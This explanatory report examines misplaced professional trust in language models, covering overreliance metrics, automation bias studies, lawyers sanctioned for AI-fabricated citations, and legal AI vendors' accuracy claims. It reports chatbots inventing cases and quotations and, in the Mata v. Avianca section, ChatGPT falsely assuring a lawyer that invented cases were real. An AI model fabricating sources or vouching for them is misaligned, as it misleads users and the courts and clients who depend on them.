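# AI hype, anthropomorphism and automation bias as causes of professionals' misplaced trust in language models

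## What is misplaced trust, and how can it be measured?

Misplaced trust in a language model is trust that does not match how reliable the model is on the task. Suppose a tax adviser asks a chatbot for the deadline for registering a client's new business. The reply gives a date, cites a regulation and explains the rule clearly, so the adviser copies it into an email. The date is wrong, and the adviser could have found the right one on the tax authority's website in two minutes.

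Commentators commonly attribute such errors by lawyers, doctors, consultants and other professionals to three causes: marketing that overstates what the tools do, the tendency to credit a chatbot with understanding, and the tendency to accept automated advice without checking further. To test whether any of the three is to blame, researchers need a way to recognise and count misplaced trust, which is harder than the adviser's email suggests.

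### How a language model can be fluent and wrong

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) based on the text so far, picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that came next in the writing gets a higher probability. In a later stage, people or other programs grade whole answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers with good grades. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before a final answer, and many products run a web search and add the results to the text the model works from.

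The basic loop does not check finished sentences against the facts. A false registration date can follow "you must register by" as smoothly as a true one. The most likely continuation is usually the right date when the training text covers a rule often and consistently, but when the rule is obscure, changed last year, or differs between countries, it may be a date that only resembles the dates in such sentences. Model output that is fluent and plausible but false or invented, such as a court case that does not exist, is usually called a hallucination. Web search reduces the risk but does not remove it, since a model can still produce a sentence that the retrieved page does not support.

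A language model's wording gives readers little warning that a claim is false. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that models present fabricated content in the same confident prose as facts. It adds that human graders often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, so grading may itself push models to sound confident.

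A good record on one task is also weak evidence of performance on the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged". Systems that could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science still struggled, as of February 2026, to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Later models may well do better on those two tasks, but the point here is that performance is uneven. The same degree of trust can be sensible for a summary and badly misplaced for a deadline, which is why the definition includes the words "on the task at hand".

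### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

In this field, trust is an attitude, the user's belief that a system's output is dependable. Reliance means acting on the output, whatever the user believes about it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite having the expertise to reject it. The programmer has relied too much on the code, whatever he or she might say about AI on a questionnaire.

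Trust and reliance often go together, but Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time, reducing workload and exploring what a system can do among the reasons for relying on it. A busy adviser may think a chatbot rather unreliable and still paste in a date it gives. This is careless, perhaps negligent, but hard to call misplaced trust, and correcting her beliefs about chatbots would not prevent it.

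Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

A high rate of following advice does not by itself show misplaced trust. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and two advisers each accept 90 of its answers. One accepts the 90 right answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones. The other accepts all 10 wrong answers and 80 of the right ones, and so overrelies ten times and underrelies ten times. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula for the acceptance rate, or agreement fraction, as the number of decisions that match the system's divided by the total number of decisions. It is easy to compute, and eight of the 22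 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report it, but it does not measure whether the advice was correct.

Agreement is also a flawed measure of reliance because an adviser who worked out the date herself and then saw the same date from the chatbot has agreed with it without relying on it. Many experimenters therefore record a first decision, show the advice, and then ask for a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the first decision to define the outcomes more narrowly. When the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, switching to the advice is overreliance and keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance. When the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct AI reliance and refusing to switch is incorrect self-reliance.

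Raees and Papangelis show that researchers disagree about whether it is overreliance when a person starts with a wrong answer, sees advice that is also wrong, and stays wrong. An older method, which ten of the 22 experiments use, counts this case as overreliance. A newer method, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 and another ten experiments use, excludes it because the advice did not change anything. The newer method isolates the influence of the advice better, but it requires a first answer to compare with the final one, and many people have no first answer when they ask a chatbot a question.

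### The three proposed causes

AI hype means public claims about AI products that go beyond the evidence for them. These claims may come from a vendor's website, a conference talk or a newspaper. They may cause misplaced trust by giving professionals an initial expectation that nobody has tested on their kind of work. The individual facts in such a claim may all be true. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems achieved gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. An advertisement that used this result to sell software for reviewing leases would be hype, because the result is no evidence about leases.

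Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as understanding, intention or feeling, to something that is not human. Chatbots can prompt it because their output includes follow-up questions and expressions of sympathy. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the output also resembles an expert's, with citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing. People who can explain a rule clearly and answer questions about it usually understand it, so listeners reasonably take a clear explanation as a sign of understanding. Users may make the same inference about a chatbot, where it is much less reliable.

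Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It can occur without exposure to marketing or a belief that the system has a mind; a plain text prompt can produce it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests that generative models may make the bias more likely because assured language can convey more confidence than the output warrants. The studies it covers did not test that idea directly. Hype and anthropomorphism presumably raise trust, whereas automation bias may change behavior without raising trust, so a record of what people did will often be consistent with all three.

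### Automation bias before chatbots

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, airlines were giving computers more cockpit work, partly to reduce human error. Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and the psychologist Linda Skitka studied the errors this introduced. For *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They described the bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

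Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that shows both. Eighty undergraduates worked at a simulated flying task, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the other instruments never did. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

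In Skitka's study, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the others. On average, they guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Their stated beliefs suggest they trusted it too little, if anything, yet they followed its wrong instructions about two times in three, even though accurate instruments were on the same screen. Overreliance is therefore poor evidence of misplaced trust, at least for students at an unfamiliar task. Skitka also distinguishes people who never look at the other information from people who see it and discount it in favour of the machine's, and the error alone doesn't show which of these happened.

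Complacency, a related idea, is insufficient monitoring of a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias is more about what a person decides to do with a recommendation or in the absence of one. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, and Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a joint explanation based on attention.

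Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice, whereas Mosier and Skitka count both errors under automation bias. It is safer to specify which error occurred than to argue over the label. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) raise a more substantial objection. They argue that complacency often seems the natural explanation when the real one may be a complex process of deciding under uncertainty that depends on the particular case, the operator's skills and the design of the tool. Likewise, the claim that a professional couldn't be bothered to check a chatbot's answer is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

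Both errors can occur when people use language models. *Black Box Warning*, a viewpoint article on infectious disease medicine, gives an example of a commission error in which a doctor might follow a model's advice and start antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient who has HIV and a cryptococcal infection. Omission errors are harder to notice. For example, a lawyer might ask a chatbot for the risks in a contract, get a list of five, and never read the clause that contains a sixth.

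### Measures, and what they leave out

The most direct way to measure misplaced trust is to ask people how often a system is right and compare their answer with its record. When Skitka did this, her student participants underestimated the system's accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Researchers more commonly use questionnaires about trust, confidence or usefulness. However, a trust rating of five out of seven can't be compared directly with a system's error rate, and Raees and Papangelis conclude that subjective ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Most of the evidence therefore comes from counting what people do.

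In a hypothetical example, an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether an expense is deductible, sees the chatbot's answer to each, and then answers again. The chatbot is wrong on 20 questions. The adviser's first answers to those 20 are right on 12 and wrong on 8. After seeing the chatbot's answers, she switches to the wrong answer on 6 of the 12 and stays wrong on all 8.

She adopted the chatbot's advice in 14 of the 20 cases where it was wrong, so her follow rate on wrong advice is 70%. This overstates the chatbot's influence, because in 8 of those 14 cases she was wrong before she saw the advice. An experimenter can correct for this by adding a comparison group that gets no advice, or by counting only changes of mind. A change from a correct first judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice is called a "negative consultation", and she had six. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach,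 Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with pathologists, uses this count because it separates automation bias from other sources of error.

The six cases in which the adviser gave up a correct judgement after wrong advice can be turned into a rate in more than one way. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all the assessments that people made with the AI, which would give the adviser 6%. Dividing by only the cases in which the first judgement was correct and the advice was wrong gives 6 out of 12, or 50%. *Knowing About Knowing* uses the complement of that second figure, relative self-reliance, which is the share of those cases in which the person kept the right answer. The same adviser's results therefore yield 70%, 50% or 6%, depending on the measure, so a reader who compares "automation bias rates" across studies should check the denominators first. Somebody who ignored all advice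 would score perfectly on relative self-reliance, so it needs to be paired with relative AI reliance, which is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched.

Any measure of this kind needs a first judgement, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review obtained one by having people decide before they saw the advice. In ordinary work, people often see the advice first. Having to commit to an answer may also make people more careful than they usually are at work. If days or weeks pass between the two answers, some people would have changed their minds even without advice.

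For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a surveyor estimates that a repair will cost £40,000, then sees a chatbot's estimate of £60,000 and settles on £50,000. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, because the surveyor moved halfway to the chatbot's estimate. Staying at £40,000 would give 0, and adopting £60,000 would give 1.

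The measure cannot show whether the surveyor was right to move toward the advice. If the repair really costs £58,000, the surveyor's error fell from £18,000 to £8,000, but if it costs £42,000, the error grew from £2,000 to £8,000. The weight is 0.5 in both cases, and it would be the same whether the surveyor split the difference without thinking or went back to the survey and found a rotten beam.

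Even a typical value can be interpreted in more than one way. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and other work that treats 50% as generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate. They also cite a study of general practitioners who judged cancer risk with an AI system and gave its advice an average weight of about 0.54. They interpret this as a moderate anchoring effect, in which a number a person has seen pulls their later judgement towards it, but by the 50% benchmark the doctors gave the advice roughly the right weight.

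Weights can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A surveyor who dropped to £35,000 after seeing the advice would have a weight of −0.25, and one who overshot to £70,000 would have a weight of 1.5. Researchers often trim such values to fit the range, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined.

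These measures are even harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the few studies of reliance on language models have mostly asked people to judge whether factual statements are true or false. A real exchange runs over many turns, and a reply may be partly right or set out arguments for two options. If a consultant adopts the model's argument but rejects its recommendation, the existing measures don't make clear whether she has relied on it.

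Follow rates also don't show whether anyone checked the output. Verification means checking an output against a source independent of the model that produced it, so asking the same chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count. A lawyer who looked up a case and misread it has the same follow rate as one who never looked. Ibrahim and colleagues propose recording verification itself, for example by logging which sources people open in studies with planted errors. Because verification takes time, some experimenters also impose time pressure, a limit short enough to constrain how people do the task.

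Seven of the 22 experiments simulated the AI instead of running one, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Researchers have therefore tested their measures of reliance mostly on people who had no client, had no professional duty to check the AI's output, and often knew little about the subject.

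## What happened when professionals relied on false output, and how did they explain it?

Court records contain evidence about people who had a client and a duty to check. Lawyers in the United States, Britain and many other countries support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. A citation usually includes a volume and page number, so anyone with access to a legal database can look up the decision in a few minutes. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. If a cited decision does not exist, the judge can order the lawyer to explain, sometimes under oath, how it got into the filing.

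### Mata v. Avianca

The first such case to become widely known was a personal injury claim. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. The judge, Castel (2023), wrote in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* that Schwartz normally worked in state courts and that his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and "falsely assumed was like a super search engine".

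Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing. It did so without citing any cases, so he asked for supporting cases, then specific holdings, then more cases. ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of decisions, which Schwartz quoted in a filing of 1 March 2023 without having the full text of any of the decisions.

Schwartz testified that he had authenticated two of the cases in his firm's database, but that he had searched for another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it. He supposed that it was unpublished, that somebody had appealed it, or that it was hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told Judge Castel. In Skitka's terms, he had by his own account seen the contrary information and discounted it. Castel could not tell whether the failed search came before the March filing or only before a later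 one, but either way Schwartz submitted *Varghese* to the court after failing to find it.

His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. Castel could not find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce them. The lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* excerpt starts as a claim over one man's death, turns into a claim by another man who had missed a flight because of overbooking, and stops without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". A lawyer who read it with any care would have had reason to doubt it, even without searching a database.

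Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake, and got replies that the cases were real and could be found in the main legal databases. In a May affidavit, he said these assurances had misled him. In June he said instead that he had asked only after the judge raised the possibility of sanctions, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was invented, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicion. The same screenshots are therefore consistent with either misplaced trust or a test of a source he no longer trusted, and under both accounts, asking ChatGPT did not verify the cases.

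Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's lawyers raised it.

### Relying on a colleague to check

In January 2025 a jury in Chicago awarded $24 million against the city's housing authority, finding that lead paint in one of its apartments had caused brain damage in two children. The authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, challenged the verdict in a motion that cited a nonexistent case, *Mack v. Anderson*, on the main dispute about evidence at the trial. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, Judge Cushing (2025) counted fourteen misrepresentations of the law in the motion. In one of them, the firm cited a real Illinois Supreme Court decision as approving the reduction of a $12 million verdict, when the court had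 refused to reduce it.

Danielle Malaty, a partner licensed for eleven years, had drafted the section with ChatGPT. She told Cushing she knew that ChatGPT could hallucinate, but not that it could make up a case with a name and publication details. She had not read the cases, and she expected other partners to review her draft. Larry Mason, the partner whose signature was on the motion, had given it a "final look-through" for typos and factual accuracy, but apparently nobody tried to look up *Mack*. Mason said that nobody expected him to check more than 58 citations and that the firm prohibited AI, so he had no reason to suspect an invented case.

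Other evidence casts doubt on both explanations. Malaty had written about the use of AI in legal work, and the day before she addressed Cushing, another judge had sanctioned her in a different case over about twelve invalid citations from ChatGPT. She did not mention this when Cushing asked about her trustworthiness. A letter from Mason's firm shows that its ban on unapproved AI ended on 12 March 2025, five days before the filing, and that the new policy required lawyers to review AI output meticulously. Mason also falsely insisted three times that only one citation was at issue.

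Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Mason to pay $10,000, and he struck two sections of the motion. He did not sanction Malaty, partly because the Illinois rule applies to the lawyer who signs and partly because she had already lost her job.

Goldberg Segalla already had reason to know of the danger. In *Fake Cases Real Consequences*, an article about the Mata case on the firm's own website, Lyon (2023) had warned lawyers against placing "unwarranted or unearned trust" in any technology.

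A similar division of labour failed in Mississippi, in a dispute over a contract with the city of Aberdeen. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes how lawyers on both sides cited cases that did not exist. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer and a local lawyer who shared responsibility under the court's rules, and neither local lawyer checked their colleague's filings. In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four from the case. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each. She fined the out-of-state lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from her district for two years.

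Hype, anthropomorphism and automation bias do little to explain why the signing lawyers failed to check. Mason said it had not occurred to him that a colleague would use AI, and LoDuca said he had trusted a man he had worked with for more than 25 years. Both misplaced their trust in a person rather than a model, and a lawyer who receives a colleague's draft may not know that it contains model output.

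### Relying on AI to check AI

Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of several companies that the toy maker Flycatcher sued in New York for trademark infringement (*Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*). In a June 2025 brief, he cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He told Judge Failla that he had put his work through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, used a citation checker, Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He never checked the citations himself. He said he "didn't have the time" to go to a bar association library, where he could have used the two main legal databases.

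When a lawyer for another defendant sent Feldman a list of the false citations, he replied that his tools "did not flag the inaccuracies". This resembles the omission errors in the aviation studies. Running a brief through a second program could count as verification if the program looked up every citation in a database of real decisions, but Feldman conceded in the same reply that his tools did not verify citations to Westlaw, one of the two databases at the library.

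Failla believed little of this. She accepted that AI had invented the cases but found Feldman's account of his research incoherent, so only his word supports the claim that there were three rounds of review. She held that he would have broken the rule even if his account were true, because he had submitted cases without reading them.

Feldman continued to file false material after Failla ordered him to explain himself. His response invoked the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and attributed to the Mata opinion a quotation that does not appear in it. Failla traced the words to a post on Goldberg Segalla's website summarising Lyon's analysis. A month later, while waiting for the hearing, Feldman submitted a further brief with another nonexistent case. In February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so his client lost without a ruling on its defence. In October, according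 to the National Law Review (2026), she awarded $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the false citations, after cutting the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman was a solo practitioner with limited means.

According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a Louisiana lawyer used the chatbot Claude to write a motion in a personal injury case. After a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, though he granted part of the motion.

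The lawyer said he had believed the output was accurate. He must have known that Claude fabricated quotations, since he had just seen it happen in the same document. Perhaps he thought that pointing out the errors would be enough. That would be sensible with a human assistant, who would go back to the decisions and copy out the right words, but a chatbot may simply generate new text that looks like a correction. Or perhaps he just wanted the motion finished.

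### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely cited list, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained an allegation. The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The Straits Times reported 1,600 in June 2026. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed the list.

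Most of the people in it are not professionals. Of the 1,492 entries Vaquill counted from the United States, 885 concern people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee found a similar pattern in Britain. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, he counted 38 decisions, 21 involving people without a lawyer and 10 involving lawyers. In October, Lee (2026) announced in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that his tracker had since grown to 100 suspected and confirmed cases.

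Still, the number of US entries involving lawyers has grown quickly. Vaquill counts 4 for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October. Some of the increase could come from better detection. eDiscovery Today doubts this, arguing that better detection would also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the list consists of court decisions, and judges rarely have reason to recheck the citations in closed cases, so many early fabrications may have gone unnoticed.

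Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. Among the 158 entries with a dollar amount, the median was $3,000. Only 117 entries name the tool the lawyer used. About half of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold specifically to lawyers.

### The explanations

The lawyers' explanations fall into four kinds: ignorance, belief in the tool, reliance on a colleague and haste.

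Professionals could most plausibly claim ignorance in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. By 2026 judges had little patience with that excuse. One of the out-of-state lawyers in the Mississippi case said she did not know what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock found that she had kept citing nonexistent cases after learning of the problem, and called her apology insincere. Malaty claimed that she knew about hallucinations but had misjudged how far they could go. If that is true, a general warning that chatbots make mistakes would not have been enough. She needed to know that a case with a name, a court and a page number could be entirely made up.

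The lawyers believed different things about their tools. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was retrieving documents, and a search engine that returns a document is good evidence that the document exists. He did not say that he thought it understood aviation law. His trust was misplaced, but it didn't require anthropomorphism. The closest he came to treating ChatGPT as a person was in his May affidavit, where he wrote that it had "assured the reliability of its content". The second out-of-state lawyer in Mississippi had used a research tool that her firm built in-house, and she told Aycock that it was not designed for Mississippi law. Her trust in it might have been reasonable for another state's law, though not for Mississippi's.

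Users have since found it harder to tell searching from generating. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from November 2026 about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. Someone who searches the internet this way may never have decided to consult a chatbot.

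Lawyers' explanation that they relied on a colleague is often true as far as it goes, because law firms divide work this way, but it is also convenient. Vaquill describes a 2023 Colorado case in which a lawyer discovered the false citations before a hearing, did not alert the court, and then falsely blamed an intern.

Haste, in the sense of a tight deadline, is the explanation that the details support least. Schwartz's side had obtained a one-month extension before filing, and the Chicago firm had also received extra time. Feldman said he was too busy to visit the library in June, but he cited another nonexistent case in August, when the judge was already examining his citations. A heavy workload can discourage checking even when no deadline is close, and The Straits Times, citing Charlotin's database, reports that time pressure is compounding the problem. Finding out whether haste reduces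 checking requires experiments.

In the judges' and reporters' accounts, none of these lawyers blamed a vendor's advertising. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and relatives, which might count as exposure to hype, but the opinion does not record what the reports claimed.

### What the cases cannot show

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the database. The 361 entries would amount to about one in 28 if US lawyers had filed 10,000 AI-assisted documents in 2026, or about one in 2,800 if they had filed a million. Both rates would also leave out false citations that nobody noticed.

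The database contains only failures, which also limits what we can learn from it about causes. Many lawyers who check every citation are presumably busy, new to the technology or fond of their chatbot too. To find out whether any of these factors leads to misplaced trust, a researcher would have to compare lawyers who checked with lawyers who did not.

Courts are unusually good at exposing this kind of error because the other side has a motive to look up every citation, and the judge can demand an explanation and publish it. Journalism exposes errors through published corrections, but readers don't get a transcript of the reporter answering questions under oath. Willison (2026) quotes a correction from the New York Times, which had presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a remark he had made. Normally no opponent reads a consultant's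 memo or a doctor's note, and if a client finds an invented source, the two sides can settle the matter privately. The large number of legal cases is therefore poor evidence that lawyers are more careless than other professionals.

These explanations call for caution because a lawyer facing sanctions has good reason to profess trust in the tool. Failla explains that a judge who imposes sanctions on her own initiative must find bad faith, which includes suspecting that something is false and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A lawyer who says he sincerely believed the chatbot is denying that state of mind. Contrition can also reduce the penalty. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court that would probably have imposed a lighter one in February 2026 if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Judges also write at greatest length about lawyers who made matters worse after the false output was discovered,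 so the most detailed explanations tend to come from people the judges did not believe.

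## Does marketing make professionals expect too much?

None of the lawyers described so far blamed a vendor's advertising, but others have. Damien Charlotin, who keeps the list of court cases, quotes one of them in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). The lawyer had hesitated to use AI because of "horror stories" about invented case law. Then a vendor called Eve gave several presentations at the firm and gave assurances that its program had safeguards to minimise hallucinations, and the lawyer started drafting with it. In another case, an attorney told the court that relying on the research tool Lexis+ AI was reasonable because of its "explicit assurance of citation accuracy", and quoted the vendor's blog post. The court imposed a $3,500 fine.

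Lawyers in trouble have an obvious motive to blame a salesperson, but their account is plausible, and simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

### How a claim can outweigh experience

Suppose an advertisement puts a research tool's accuracy at 98%. A new user has no experience of the tool, so the advertisement sets her expectation when she reads the first answers. How quickly she revises it depends on how much weight she gives the claim, which we can express as a number of imaginary past answers. If she gives it the weight of 100 answers, she starts as if she had already checked 100 and found 2 wrong. She then checks 20 real answers and finds 4 wrong:

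expected error rate = (2 + 4) / (100 + 20) = 5%

She still expects only one answer in 20 to be wrong, although one in five of those she checked was. This estimate follows a standard Bayesian rule for updating a rate. If errors continued at the same rate, she would have to check 80 answers in all, and find 16 wrong, before she expected an error rate of 10%. Had she given the advertisement the weight of only 10 answers, she would have expected an error rate of 14% after the first 20 checks.

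Her arithmetic is correct, and 5% would be a sensible estimate if the vendor had really tested 100 answers to questions like hers. Her mistake is to give an advertisement as much weight as such a test. A tool with a 2% error rate would make four or more errors in 20 answers only about once in 1,700 tries, so she has good reason to conclude that the advertised figure does not apply to her work. Because 20 answers is a small sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, but her estimate of 5% is below even that range.

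In practice she may not check all 20. Suppose she checks five, finds one wrong, and counts the other 15 as correct because nothing about them looked odd. Her estimate is then (2 + 1) / 120, or 2.5%, which is still close to the advertised rate. High expectations can persist in this way because people who think errors are rare see less point in looking for them.

Few people reason this neatly. Some would stop believing the advertisement at the first error, and others never believed it. The arithmetic shows that a claim can distort expectations for a long time if people give it a lot of weight, but finding out how much weight professionals give to marketing requires data.

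### What vendors promised lawyers

Legal research is the best place to compare marketing claims with performance. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns the database Westlaw, have long dominated the market, and both promoted their first AI tools as a way to avoid invented cases. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, a draft study by researchers at Stanford and Yale, quotes LexisNexis's promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

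The vendors based these claims on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works like a chatbot's web search but uses documents from the vendor's own legal database. The search can still return the wrong documents.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such tools between March and May 2024. They publicly registered their 202 questions beforehand so that they could not later select the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They graded the answers by hand and counted one as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

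Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Thomson Reuters's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to 62%, so it hallucinated nearly as often as it answered accurately. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, so retrieval helps, but less than the vendors claimed.

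Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, and it responded with a real case that a different judge had decided. The citation linked to a real document, and they accept that LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" claim could be true in that narrow sense. They also found that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any plausible but completely false response. A lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" as "correct" can therefore be badly misled by a claim that is literally true. This kind of error is also harder to catch than an invented case, because someone has to read the case as well as check that it exists.

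These percentages come from a deliberately challenging set of questions, including some designed to mislead the tools, so they are not error rates for ordinary legal work. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave each answer more room for a mistake. The tools tested date from 2024.

Vendors have since changed their wording. Charlotin compared archived copies of their websites for LLRX and found that LexisNexis had replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of a 2024 blog post, "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". The page's web address still contains the old phrase. vLex, another research company, replaced a passage headed "Safeguarding against hallucination" with advice to trust but verify. Charlotin had expected that vendors in general had once promised perfection, but the record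 was mixed. In one article, Thomson Reuters claimed to avoid hallucinations but also told lawyers to check the sources, and he found little evidence that Harvey, a prominent legal AI company, had ever promised hallucination-free output. He looked only at written marketing, and he suspects that sales staff and trainers were more optimistic in person.

### Are the claims truer now?

An independent test from July 2025 suggests that the tools had become useful, though not close to perfect. For Vals AI's *VLAIR*, law firms supplied 200 questions typical of their lawyers' research, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialist legal products scored between 78% and 81% on accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI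 Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), although their answers were shorter and sometimes lost marks for leaving out parts of the reference answer. The specialist products beat ChatGPT by an average of six points at citing valid and relevant sources. A vendor could fairly have advertised that advantage, but the test did not support a claim of greater accuracy.

The companies whose claims most needed testing were absent from the Vals AI report. LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and that vLex withdrew before publication. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw their products before it publishes, which could make the products look better overall than they are, and it had a customer relationship with at least one of the participants. LexisNexis had also withdrawn from an earlier Vals report, saying in a statement quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal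 AI Benchmark Study* (2025) that a product upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate". The complaint is fair, because the software changes every few months, but it applies equally to advertisements written before the upgrade.

Some models now come close to meeting the narrowest promise, that the sources they cite exist. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law, including in one condition where they could not search. In that condition, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented only 0.2% of their citations. A legal label did not guarantee a rate that low. GLM 5.3 Flash X Legal, which had extra legal training, invented 11.1%, compared with 14.9% for the general model it came from.

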